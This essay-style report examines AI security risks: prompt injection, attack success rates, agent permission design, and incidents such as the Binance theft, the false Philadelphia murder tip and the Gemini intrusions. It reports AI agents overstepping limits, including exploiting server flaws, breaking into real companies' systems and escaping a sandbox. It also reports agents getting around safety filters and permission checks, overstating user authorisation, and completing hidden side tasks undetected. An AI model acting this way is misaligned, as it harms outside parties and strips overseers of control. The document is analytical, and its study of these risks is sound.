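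A language model doesn't process commands separately from other text. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the email to be summarised as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to give less weight to any instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions but doesn't rule it out for every email, whereas a parameterised query stops a database from running any value it is given as a command.

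Developers also can't just make the model ignore all instructions in documents. A user who types "do what my manager asks in this message" wants the model to follow the manager's instructions. Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on what the user meant, and the model has to judge that from the text.

The Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, gives the example of an assistant that summarises a document from a business partner. The document contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address, which the assistant treats as part of its task. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the instruction.

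Such weaknesses have turned up in widely used products. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) describes three flaws that the security company Tenable found in Google's Gemini products, including the browsing tool. Google fixed all three. A company can block one route like this, but the model may still follow instructions that reach it by another.

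### How often do the attacks succeed?

Since developers can't rule out prompt injection, some measure how often it works. Anthropic publishes success rates in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. VentureBeat describes the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

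Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can send many emails or plant text on many pages. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If attempts were independent, a 17.8% chance of success on each would give an attacker a 79% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Reaching 79% against Opus 4.6 took 200 attempts, so the attempts were not independent. The model probably resisted some attacks consistently and often failed against others.

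Models released soon afterwards were much harder to hijack. The notes *Prompt Injection Robustness* give Anthropic's figures for three models. The computer-use results are for models that could reason at length before acting.

| Model | Operating a computer, one attempt | Using a browser, no safeguards | Using a browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
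| Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0% |

Mythos Preview's 0.68% is one success in 148, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Even a very low rate leaves some risk from a persistent attacker. At 0.43% per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, for the same reason as with Opus 4.6, unless the attacker learns from each failure.

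Progress since April has been less even. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's defences, succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 0.41% of coding tests, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In its own June report, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and April's Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety, so Mythos 5 was apparently a little easier to hijack than Mythos Preview. However, it had the best result yet on an external benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

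### What a hijacked agent can reach

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running programs. To do this, it needs credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, and permission to use them. Someone who hijacks an agent that can only write summaries can make it write a false summary. If the agent can also make payments, the hijacker may be able to take money.

A hijacked agent is hard to detect because it uses a genuine account with genuine permissions. As 이 points out, a successful login shows which account is acting, but not that the company wanted the action. A system that only checks identity will therefore let the agent through.

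Companies can limit the damage from malicious outside instructions by granting AI systems fewer permissions. A program that summarises documents doesn't need access to every customer's record or the ability to send files to any address. If it lacks either one, it can't send out the customer list, even if the model follows an instruction to do so. Companies can also separate permission to view data from permission to change it, and permission to draft messages from permission to send them. They should build these limits into the surrounding system, because a written instruction to ignore outside orders works only if the model follows it.

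A developer can also split the work between two models. In a system that pays invoices, for example, one model reads the invoices but has no other access, and can return only an amount, a date and a supplier's number. The other has access to the payment system but never sees the invoices. Text hidden in an invoice could still make the first model report a false amount, but it couldn't give the second model new instructions. This design works poorly when the second model needs free text, for example to reply to a complaint.

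Restricting permissions also makes agents less useful. To arrange a meeting with a client, an assistant has to read a private calendar and send a message outside the company. Asking the user to approve every message would be safer, but it would take time, and people who have approved 100 harmless messages may not read the next one carefully.

### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm without being hijacked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its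 web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a public website for tips about unsolved killings in Philadelphia. On 18 July, it wrote in the site's form that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

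Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions protects people only from the mistakes its writer anticipated. If the software had blocked all form submissions, the model couldn't have sent its fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, whatever its instructions said. The police treated the tip as spam and did not investigate it, but they criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour by its models.

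Other AI developers' models have entered real companies' systems during security tests. On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, had asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company as an exercise. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the fictional name matched a real internet domain because of human error, and that some test environments had internet access by mistake.

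*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes how Gemini used simple methods to break into three companies' systems. In one case, it guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it used credentials it found in a public code repository. Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it did no damage. Google also said this was not misalignment, meaning that the model had not pursued its own aims against its developer's wishes. That distinction matters for correcting the model, but the companies suffered an intrusion either way.

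Similar tests by Irregular led to breaches involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so one supplier's mistakes exposed outsiders to several developers' models. According to a source Sabin cites, the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular says it told the developers in late July and has fixed all known problems on its side.

Finding out what AI agents have done can take a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained access to outsiders' systems after testers wrongly told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts the company had overlooked, and it went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic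 then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as serious.

In a different test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the model was doing a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards switched off. But on a disconnected network, the same behaviour wouldn't have affected anyone outside the test. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

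### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The attack involved one of the company's internal AI tools, though most of the operation used older methods. The dates below come from Binance's report, as described in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
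|---|---|
| June | Engineer A clicks a malicious advertisement and installs a tampered programming tool; Binance replaces the computer and credentials, but the attackers have learned who works on its wallets |
| September | A fake recruiter persuades Engineer B to download an "assignment" containing malicious code |
| 20 October | From B's computer, the attackers use an internal AI tool to compromise the computers of A and Engineer C |
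| 29 October | The attackers log on to C's computer, use a credential stolen from A to install their own program, and empty several wallets within minutes |

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, sees the AI tool as the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to install programs. "None of it required a model," he said. He also called the hack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a victim's AI tools.

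The facts support the claim that the attack didn't require AI, but not that the attackers used none. In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) suggests that AI might have fabricated the personal photographs and videos on the social media account that the fake recruiter shared, though nobody has established this. Muncaster's account also doesn't establish whether the attackers tricked the AI tool with hidden instructions or just used access that B already had. If they just used B's access, an ordinary tool for managing employees' computers might have worked equally well.

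Landymore's title is misleading about the cause of the theft. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Engineer A had wanted to install an AI coding tool, but the tampered software was Homebrew, a widely used program for installing other software. The report doesn't trace the theft to AI-written code.

Binance has rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. Segal's main advice is never to run unvetted code from outsiders on a work computer, but to run it in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. This would have stopped the attack earlier. A virtual machine also limits the damage an AI agent can do when it runs unfamiliar code.

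### Flaws in AI-written code

AI can find flaws in software, but it can also add them by writing more code. Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines a month with one security flaw per 1,000 lines, and releases all ten flaws. With AI, the team writes 40,000 lines a month of the same quality, which contain 40 flaws. If an AI reviewer catches 80% of these before release, the team releases eight flaws a month, two fewer than it did without AI.

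A reviewer is less useful if it has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. Suppose ten of the 40 flaws are of a type that neither model can detect. The reviewer misses all ten and catches 80% of the other 30, leaving six. The team now releases 16 flaws a month, up from the original ten a month. Using a different model or a human expert as the reviewer helps only if that reviewer has different blind spots.

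AI code review can miss serious flaws, and a company that trusts it may decide that it doesn't need a human review. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the built-in software of its Coldcard wallet, a device for storing bitcoin. The tools missed a critical flaw in how parts of the software interacted, which let attackers steal more than $100 million in 2026, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database. Human reviewers overlook such interactions too, and the summary doesn't establish who or what wrote the flawed code.

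Public records can't show whether AI currently adds more flaws than it removes. A CVE record doesn't indicate whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line, and flaws that developers catch before release usually never get a CVE. The surge in disclosures in 2026 could include many old human mistakes, many recent AI mistakes, or both. To separate them, researchers would need to know which code came from AI and compare its rate of flaws per thousand lines with that of human code that does similar work. They would also have to count the flaws that reached users, since a model that makes more mistakes in its first draft might correct most of them when it tests its code.

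More capable models could both write and review code better. Anthropic lets all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, though it restricts other security work. A programmer can therefore have the model check code it has just written. Whether this reduces the number of flaws that reach users depends on how much more code people then release, and on whether they run the check and fix what it finds.

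### Does greater capability help?

For prompt injection, newer models have mostly been better, but expected losses depend on more than the success rate. If an agent reads N malicious texts in a year, each has a probability p of hijacking it, and the average hijacking costs L, the expected annual loss is

N × p × L.

Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, p for a single attempt on a computer fell 41-fold, from 17.8% to 0.43%. Suppose a company responds by letting its agent handle ten times as many outside messages, including ten times as many malicious ones, and access accounts worth five times as much. N × L is then 50 times as large, so the expected loss rises by about a fifth. The company may still gain overall from the agent's extra work, but customers whose data it holds could bear much of the added risk.

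Newer models also seem less reckless. The notes *Reckless Agentic Behavior* report that in one set of coding tests, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18 to 25% of the time, compared with 40 to 48% for Opus 4.6. The tests supplied the beginning of each model's response, so these rates don't show how often the models would take such actions in normal use. A company might reasonably respond to the lower rate by supervising its agents less. But if it stopped checking destructive actions before they ran, half as many mistakes could do more harm than before.

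The September system card reports that later progress was mixed. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit restrictions. But it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, which could help an attacker who pretends to be an administrator. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. The company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in security tests.

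In rare cases during Anthropic's own use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off for the same purpose. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. At just under that rate, a service that produces ten million responses a day could have almost 1,000 such cases daily.

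A less capable model might have stopped when it met an obstacle. But not every harmful action requires a capable model. The false police tip came from one of Anthropic's smaller models and required only filling in a form. Fewer permissions would reduce both kinds of risk if the software enforcing them works, but that software can have flaws. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a model that is better at finding flaws can also find them in the software that restricts it.

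## Are these risks different in kind from those of earlier technologies?

Swindlers fooled clerks and programs ran out of control long before AI agents existed. If AI's risks are only larger versions of older ones, people can respond mainly by doing more of what already works. But if some differ in kind, part of that response will fail no matter how much people spend on it.

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2021) predicted that AI systems would exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems as well as in computers. "It's not just a difference in degree; it's a difference in kind," he wrote, though he then admitted to "a bit of hyperbole". He defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor foresaw. Companies hack the tax code, for example, when they combine Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to shift profits to tax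 havens.

### Schneier's argument, premise by premise

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Human limits keep hacking down. Finding a new hack takes expertise and luck, and even ruthless people have limited time and worry about punishment.
2. AI systems don't have these limits. They can work faster, on more targets and in more areas of life, which Schneier calls speed, scale and scope.
3. Laws and institutions developed to deal with human hackers, at a human pace.
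4. AI hacking could therefore become a problem that society can no longer manage.

Sophistication, the ability to do what only experts could do before, was added to the list later. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* includes it in an account of Schneier's views. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) write that AI agents now sometimes surpass elite human hackers in sophistication, though the three describe their predictions as speculation.

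There is good evidence that attackers' human limits protect people because, as Herley argued, most people weren't worth the cost of attacking. AI most clearly removes one of these limits, the shortage of skilled labour. It is less clear that AI removes them all, since computing costs money and a criminal who runs an AI system can still go to prison.

Institutions are often slow, but not always. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI* contrasts software companies, which can patch a flaw in days, with legislatures, which usually take years to amend a tax code. Several American administrations have tried and failed to close the carried interest loophole, which lobbyists defend. But when Congress limited property tax deductions in 2017, the tax authority acted quickly. People planned to avoid the limit by paying the next year's tax early, and the authority ruled before the end of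 the year that most of them couldn't.

Faster hacking is only a difference in degree until it makes some protection stop working. Suppose thieves take ten days to empty a stolen bank account and the bank takes three days to freeze it. If the thieves halve their time to five days, the bank still stops them. If they halve it again, to two and a half days, the bank is too late. Both changes double the thieves' speed, but only the second leaves customers unprotected. If the bank then learns to freeze accounts within a day, customers are protected again, so a change in kind can be temporary.

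The protection that fails may be a rule, a price or a habit. American agencies must invite public comments on many planned regulations, which works only if most comments come from real people. In 2017 one agency received 22 million comments on a single proposal. Perhaps half were submitted under stolen identities, and crude software produced many of the comments. In the invented example, the price of an attempt protected the 900 poorest targets until it fell below $50. People habitually recognise colleagues by voice on the telephone, but Schneier cites a 2019 report of fraudsters who stole £200,000 by using AI to manipulate a voice.

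This gives Schneier's phrase a definite meaning, close to the threshold test: AI makes a difference in kind when it defeats a protection that people relied on. But a risk can meet that standard without being new. If every lock in a town stopped working, for example, burglary would change dramatically but would not be a new crime.

Schneier (2026) has since sounded more cautious. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay written with Barath Raghavan, he called Mythos Preview "a real but incremental step". This is compatible with his earlier position, because the essay also describes "shifting baseline syndrome", in which people compare each step with the one before and miss the total change. Models from a year earlier might have found the same flaws, but models from five years earlier couldn't have. The time horizons that Lyptus measured also grew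 through a series of doublings that were each undramatic. Whether AI looks different in kind therefore depends partly on the year one compares it with.

### A count of privacy incidents

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines this question systematically for privacy. As its baseline for privacy risks before modern AI, it uses a taxonomy that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006. Solove's taxonomy doesn't depend on any particular technology, and it divides privacy problems into four groups: collecting information, processing it, spreading it, and invading people's lives directly.

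The researchers took their cases from a public database of AI controversies curated by journalism professionals. Of its 1,049 cases, 364 carried a privacy label. They removed those that didn't involve AI or had not put users' privacy at risk, which left 310. They also checked 69 randomly chosen cases without the label and found 11 more, making 321. For each incident they decided what AI had done to the risk:

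- AI *created* the risk if its abilities or requirements were what made the risk possible. An example is pornography that puts a real person's face on someone else's body.
- AI *worsened* the risk if the root cause lay elsewhere but AI increased its scale, scope, frequency or intensity. South Korea's justice ministry, for instance, tried to build a system for identifying travellers from photographs of over 100 million foreign visitors.
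- Otherwise, AI *did not meaningfully change* the risk. In Germany, the Covid contact-tracing app Luca supplied location data that helped police find witnesses, which it could have done without AI.

AI created or worsened the risk in 298 of the 321 incidents (92.8%). The results vary greatly by type of risk, and one incident can involve several types.

| Type of risk | Incidents | Created | Worsened | Unchanged |
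|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 150 | 0 | 134 | 16 |
| Exclusion (using data without people's knowledge or control) | 149 | 0 | 73 | 76 |
| Identification | 124 | 124 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggregation (combining data to infer more) | 49 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 45 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Insecurity (failing to protect stored data) | 17 | 0 | 5 | 12 |

The 92.8% of incidents in which AI created or worsened a risk include many in which it left another risk unchanged. AI made no difference to exclusion in 76 incidents, but only 23 incidents fall outside the 92.8%, so AI must have created or worsened some other risk in at least 53 of the 76. Insecurity also changed little. The hackers who broke into Verkada, a company that sells security cameras with face recognition, exploited ordinary security failings, although AI made what they accessed more revealing.

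The split between created and worsened risks is less reliable than the 92.8% total. The researchers defined a risk as worsened if AI only increased its scale, and they classified surveillance this way. But they classified larger-scale identification as created, for example when Facebook recognised faces in photographs that its users uploaded. Reclassifying such cases as worsened would leave the total unchanged but make AI's effects look much less new. The researchers measured very high agreement between two coders on the type of risk, but they decided whether AI had created or worsened it by discussing each incident, so the agreement score doesn't cover the judgement that matters most here.

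The result also depends on how finely one divides the categories. The only category that Lee and colleagues added to Solove's list is phrenology and physiognomy, the practice of inferring someone's character or sexual orientation from their face, voice or other physical features. It takes its name from pseudosciences much older than computers. The risk is ancient if it is described broadly as judging people by their faces, but recent if it is described more narrowly as using software to sort strangers' photographs by supposed sexual orientation.

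The study also doesn't show that AI is behind 93% of privacy problems, or that it changes the risk in 93% of its uses. The database contains AI products that somebody found controversial, so it leaves out both harmless uses of AI and privacy violations that didn't involve it. Each incident counts once, whether it affected one family or most of a province. The incidents date from 2012 to 2023, before AI agents could compile dossiers cheaply, and many involve cameras and face recognition, so today's mix would probably be different.

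The researchers don't present their own results as a complete break with the past. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that people widely understand AI's privacy risks as "extensions and amplifications" of older ones. The researchers turned the 12 types of risk into a tool for checking planned products. In their study, 24 practitioners used it to produce assessments, which independent experts rated highly. A list like this can evidently help designers notice risks even if it doesn't settle which ones are new.

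### The case for continuity

Solove, whose taxonomy supplied the baseline, thinks AI's privacy problems are mostly old ones that AI combines in new ways or makes larger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025), he warns against "AI exceptionalism", the belief that these problems are so unusual that the law should handle them separately. There is more data, more computing power and better analysis now than in the late twentieth century.

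He worries that a special law for AI would leave the existing failure of American privacy law in place. Much of that law lets companies do what they like with data as long as they publish a notice and people don't object. Hardly anyone reads the notices, and the system was failing long before ChatGPT.

Solove nevertheless expects AI to take some problems to "unprecedented levels", and thinks it threatens the whole structure of privacy law. Many laws restrict the collection of personal data, for example, but an AI system can infer facts that nobody collected. A shop that never asks about its customers' health might work out from their purchases who is ill. If a law stops protecting people for this reason, the risk passes the threshold test, even though Solove would call it an old one. He and Schneier therefore disagree mainly about whether the risks are new.

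In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. But email filters can still catch the fraudster's message, browsers can block the malicious website it links to, and operating systems can prevent unauthorised access. Defenders developed these measures against human attackers and can strengthen them against AI.

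Kapoor and Narayanan's best security example is the fuzzer, a program that finds bugs by feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones make it fail. Their paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) points out that fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and are free to download. Fuzzing became mainly a defensive technique because defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why the next superhuman bug-finder should require extraordinary government powers when society absorbed this one without restricting it.

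The comparison with fuzzers works better for finding flaws than for exploiting them. A fuzzer typically reports an input that makes a program crash, and a person still has to work out whether an attacker could use it. The newest models are taking over that work too. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, notes that they write effective exploits without human involvement. The security company Aisle found the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic with older, cheaper models, but Schneier stresses that finding a vulnerability isn't the same as turning it into an attack.

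Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the internet created "entirely new classes of attacks", and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But they conclude that better patching, rewards for people who report flaws and similar measures brought the earlier attacks under control. By their account, a risk can be new in kind and still be controlled by ordinary remedies. The newness of AI's risks therefore doesn't by itself justify emergency powers, though people could still lose protections they need even if AI is a normal technology.

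In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that people can predict a technology that isn't continuous with earlier ones, and that a slow transformation can still be categorically different. The objection also applies to Solove, who calls AI the future that people have long predicted.

### Worms, databases and dishonest employees

The best way to test whether a risk is new is to find its closest precedent and see whether the old remedy still works. The Morris worm is one precedent for AI systems that do things nobody asked for. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer by exploiting known flaws and guessing passwords. It often reinfected the same machines, and the extra copies slowed them until they were almost unusable. The worm disabled thousands of computers, a sizeable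 part of the internet at the time, though Morris apparently hadn't meant to do so much damage.

Software has thus been spreading at machine speed, beyond its author's intentions, for almost 40 years. Programmers responded to the worm by studying its code. Its instructions were fixed, so once programmers had read them, they knew which flaws it could use and could fix them. Reading an AI agent's weights doesn't reveal what it will do next, and an agent that is blocked may try another way in. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models combined previously unknown flaws. Isolating a machine from the network, which was also part of the response to the worm, still works against an agent.

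SQL injection, a database attack that parameterised queries prevent, is the obvious precursor of prompt injection. Programmers described it publicly in the late 1990s, and some websites are still vulnerable because their developers don't use parameterised queries. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix. The comparison therefore supports the continuity case's claim that the problem resembles earlier ones, but undermines the idea that similar solutions will work.

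Companies have always faced a risk similar to that of a hijacked AI agent, from employees with legitimate access who are dishonest or have been deceived. Companies respond by limiting what each person can do, keeping records and requiring a second signature on large payments. They also rely on employees' fear of losing their jobs or going to prison. Limits and records also work on AI agents, but courts and employers can't count on an agent to fear punishment.

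The second signature may also fail, because AI agents are often copies of the same model. Suppose a forged instruction fools a clerk one time in 100. If two clerks judge independently, it fools both one time in 10,000. If two copies of a model have the same error rate as the clerk and always agree, the forgery gets past both one time in 100, the same as with a single check. Real copies don't always agree, so the true risk probably lies between these figures.

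Copying a model also makes losses more likely to happen together. If a forgery with a 1% chance of fooling any one clerk reaches 100 bank branches, each with one clerk who judges independently, it will fool about one branch on average. If the branches instead use identical copies of a model with the same 1% chance of being fooled, the average is still one, but the forgery will usually fool none of them and will fool all 100 one time in 100. An insurer that knew only the average loss would miss the risk of every branch being fooled at once.

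### Five candidates

The table applies the three tests to the five AI risks most likely to be different in kind. The threshold column lists the protection at stake, and the novelty column compares each risk with the most similar earlier one.

| Candidate | Has it grown in amount? | Has a protection failed? | Is it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap investigation of anyone | Probably: a $16 search matched professionals who cost $284 | Yes, for many people who weren't worth an investigator's time | No: private investigators already combined public facts |
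| Mass discovery of flaws | Yes: monthly disclosures more than doubled from January to August 2026 | Partly: people who patch slowly can't count on weeks of safety | No: fuzzers did it, and a patch still removes a flaw |
| Systems that can be persuaded | Unclear: newer models resist better, but handle more data | Partly: a document that software reads can now act as an order | Partly: limits on access still work, but there is no complete fix and copies share weaknesses |
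| Systems that act unasked | Known cases are few and mostly minor | Not yet clearly: deterrence assumes that somebody chose to act | Partly: worms exceeded their authors' aims, but couldn't devise new methods |
| Expertise copied as a file | Yes: open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months | Probably, for organisations that relied on a shortage of skilled attackers | Partly: exploit kits were files too, but couldn't replace a patched exploit |

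The argument that AI's risks are like those of earlier technologies is most convincing for the mass discovery of software flaws. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them, so attackers can no longer use them against an up-to-date copy. Schneier expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, especially where software is easy to patch and check. He worries more about cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems, which may never get the patches. For those, he recommends a remedy much older than language models, which is to put them behind a tightly controlled firewall.

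People resemble the transformers more than the browser. Someone whose former partner has found her new address can't install an update, and she may not be able to move again. No firewall can protect facts that are already public. The case for a difference in kind is strongest here, provided it rests on the failed protection. It is weaker if its supporters also insist that the risk is new, because a patient detective could have taken every step of the investigation. Solove and Schneier could both accept this description and still disagree about what to call the problem.

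A better example of a new risk is that AI systems can be persuaded. A human clerk might obey a forged letter, which a database can't do. An AI agent can be fooled like the clerk, but it works with the speed and reach of a database, and the same forgery could fool thousands of identical copies. A company can still limit the damage by letting its agent read invoices but not make payments, a kind of precaution much older than computers. The new risk is in work that requires an agent to read outsiders' words and act on them, which the old precautions don't cover.

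For systems that do things nobody asked them to do, the dispute is mostly about how they will behave in future. In one of Schneier's comic examples from 2021, a programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for not hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. He compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests. An AI system told to improve performance and pass the test might find the same trick without anyone deciding to cheat. There would then be no guilty engineer to prosecute, and the threat of prosecution would not have prevented it.

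*AI as Normal Technology* answers that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Incidents such as Claude's false murder tip are partial evidence against this, because developers gave models access to real websites before the models were reliable. But the harm was small, and Anthropic then cut off that access in its internal evaluations, which is the kind of correction Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

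They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes enormous harm against its developers' wishes, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, are more pessimistic and treat such failures as a separate category from deliberate misuse. The distinction is useful here because punishing criminals does not address unintended harm.

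Grey and Segerie also argue that growing capabilities "inherently create new categories of risk". One of their main reasons is that a single person with AI's help might do what used to take a team of experts. That would pass the threshold test because it removes a bottleneck that protects people, but the attack could still be of a familiar kind.

The same question arises when expertise is stored in a file. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as something like a weapon. It restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software, while protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a warning against trying to control AI models in the same way. The episode suggests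 that a government can't easily withdraw a useful file from circulation. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the file is, because encryption software performs one task and mostly protects its users.

The Coruna kit is a closer match, because it gave criminals iPhone exploits that they probably couldn't have written themselves. But those exploits didn't work on updated phones. Someone who copies a capable open-weight model can use it to look for another flaw after each patch, and can use it on a router or a hospital's records system as well as on a phone. Unlike earlier files, which gave people the results of an expert's work, model weights increasingly supply the ability to do that work, and a defender can't remove that ability by fixing any one product.

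## What part does security play in forecasts of rapid AI progress?

Someone who copies a model's weights can catch up with the company that spent billions of dollars creating them, and several well-known forecasts of rapid AI progress depend on this possibility. In another forecast, governments restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. In the oldest forecast, the danger comes from technology advancing faster than anyone can control it.

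### How a theft could erase a lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He thought companies could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) defines AGI as technology that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people. Aschenbrenner expected AGI to take over AI research and speed it up enormously, which he called an intelligence explosion. In his chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that America's spending on AI will achieve nothing if China can steal the results.

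The chapter identifies two assets to protect, model weights and algorithmic secrets (unpublished techniques for building better models). Aschenbrenner thought the weights of 2024 models were worth little to a rival, but that a rival that stole the weights of a model capable of automating AI research could immediately start its own intelligence explosion. He thought the secrets needed protection sooner, because companies were already developing the techniques that AGI would use.

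He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power. A separate RAND report on algorithmic insights allows a rough check of this estimate. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold advantage would take a company a little over two years of secret progress, and a hundredfold advantage almost four and a half.

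*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) imagines the theft of an AI model in a month-by-month story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-2 that triples the speed of its algorithmic research. China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in 2026. Chinese spies expect only one chance to steal a model, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so they must choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one. They steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

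The thieves use an insider's administrator account to get into about 25 servers and copy around 4% of the weights from each. The file is about three terabytes, and the theft takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors traffic raises the alarm too late to stop it.

A rival that steals a model gets a better model at once and can then use it to speed up its own research. In a hypothetical example, the leader is ahead by 12 months of research at normal speed, which is the speed of people working without AI. The leader's model lets it work at three times normal speed, while its rival works at normal speed. If the rival steals the model, it makes no progress for two months while getting it to run, then works at only twice normal speed because it has fewer computers.

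| Time since the theft | Lead if there had been no theft | Lead after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 0 |
| 2 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 10 months |

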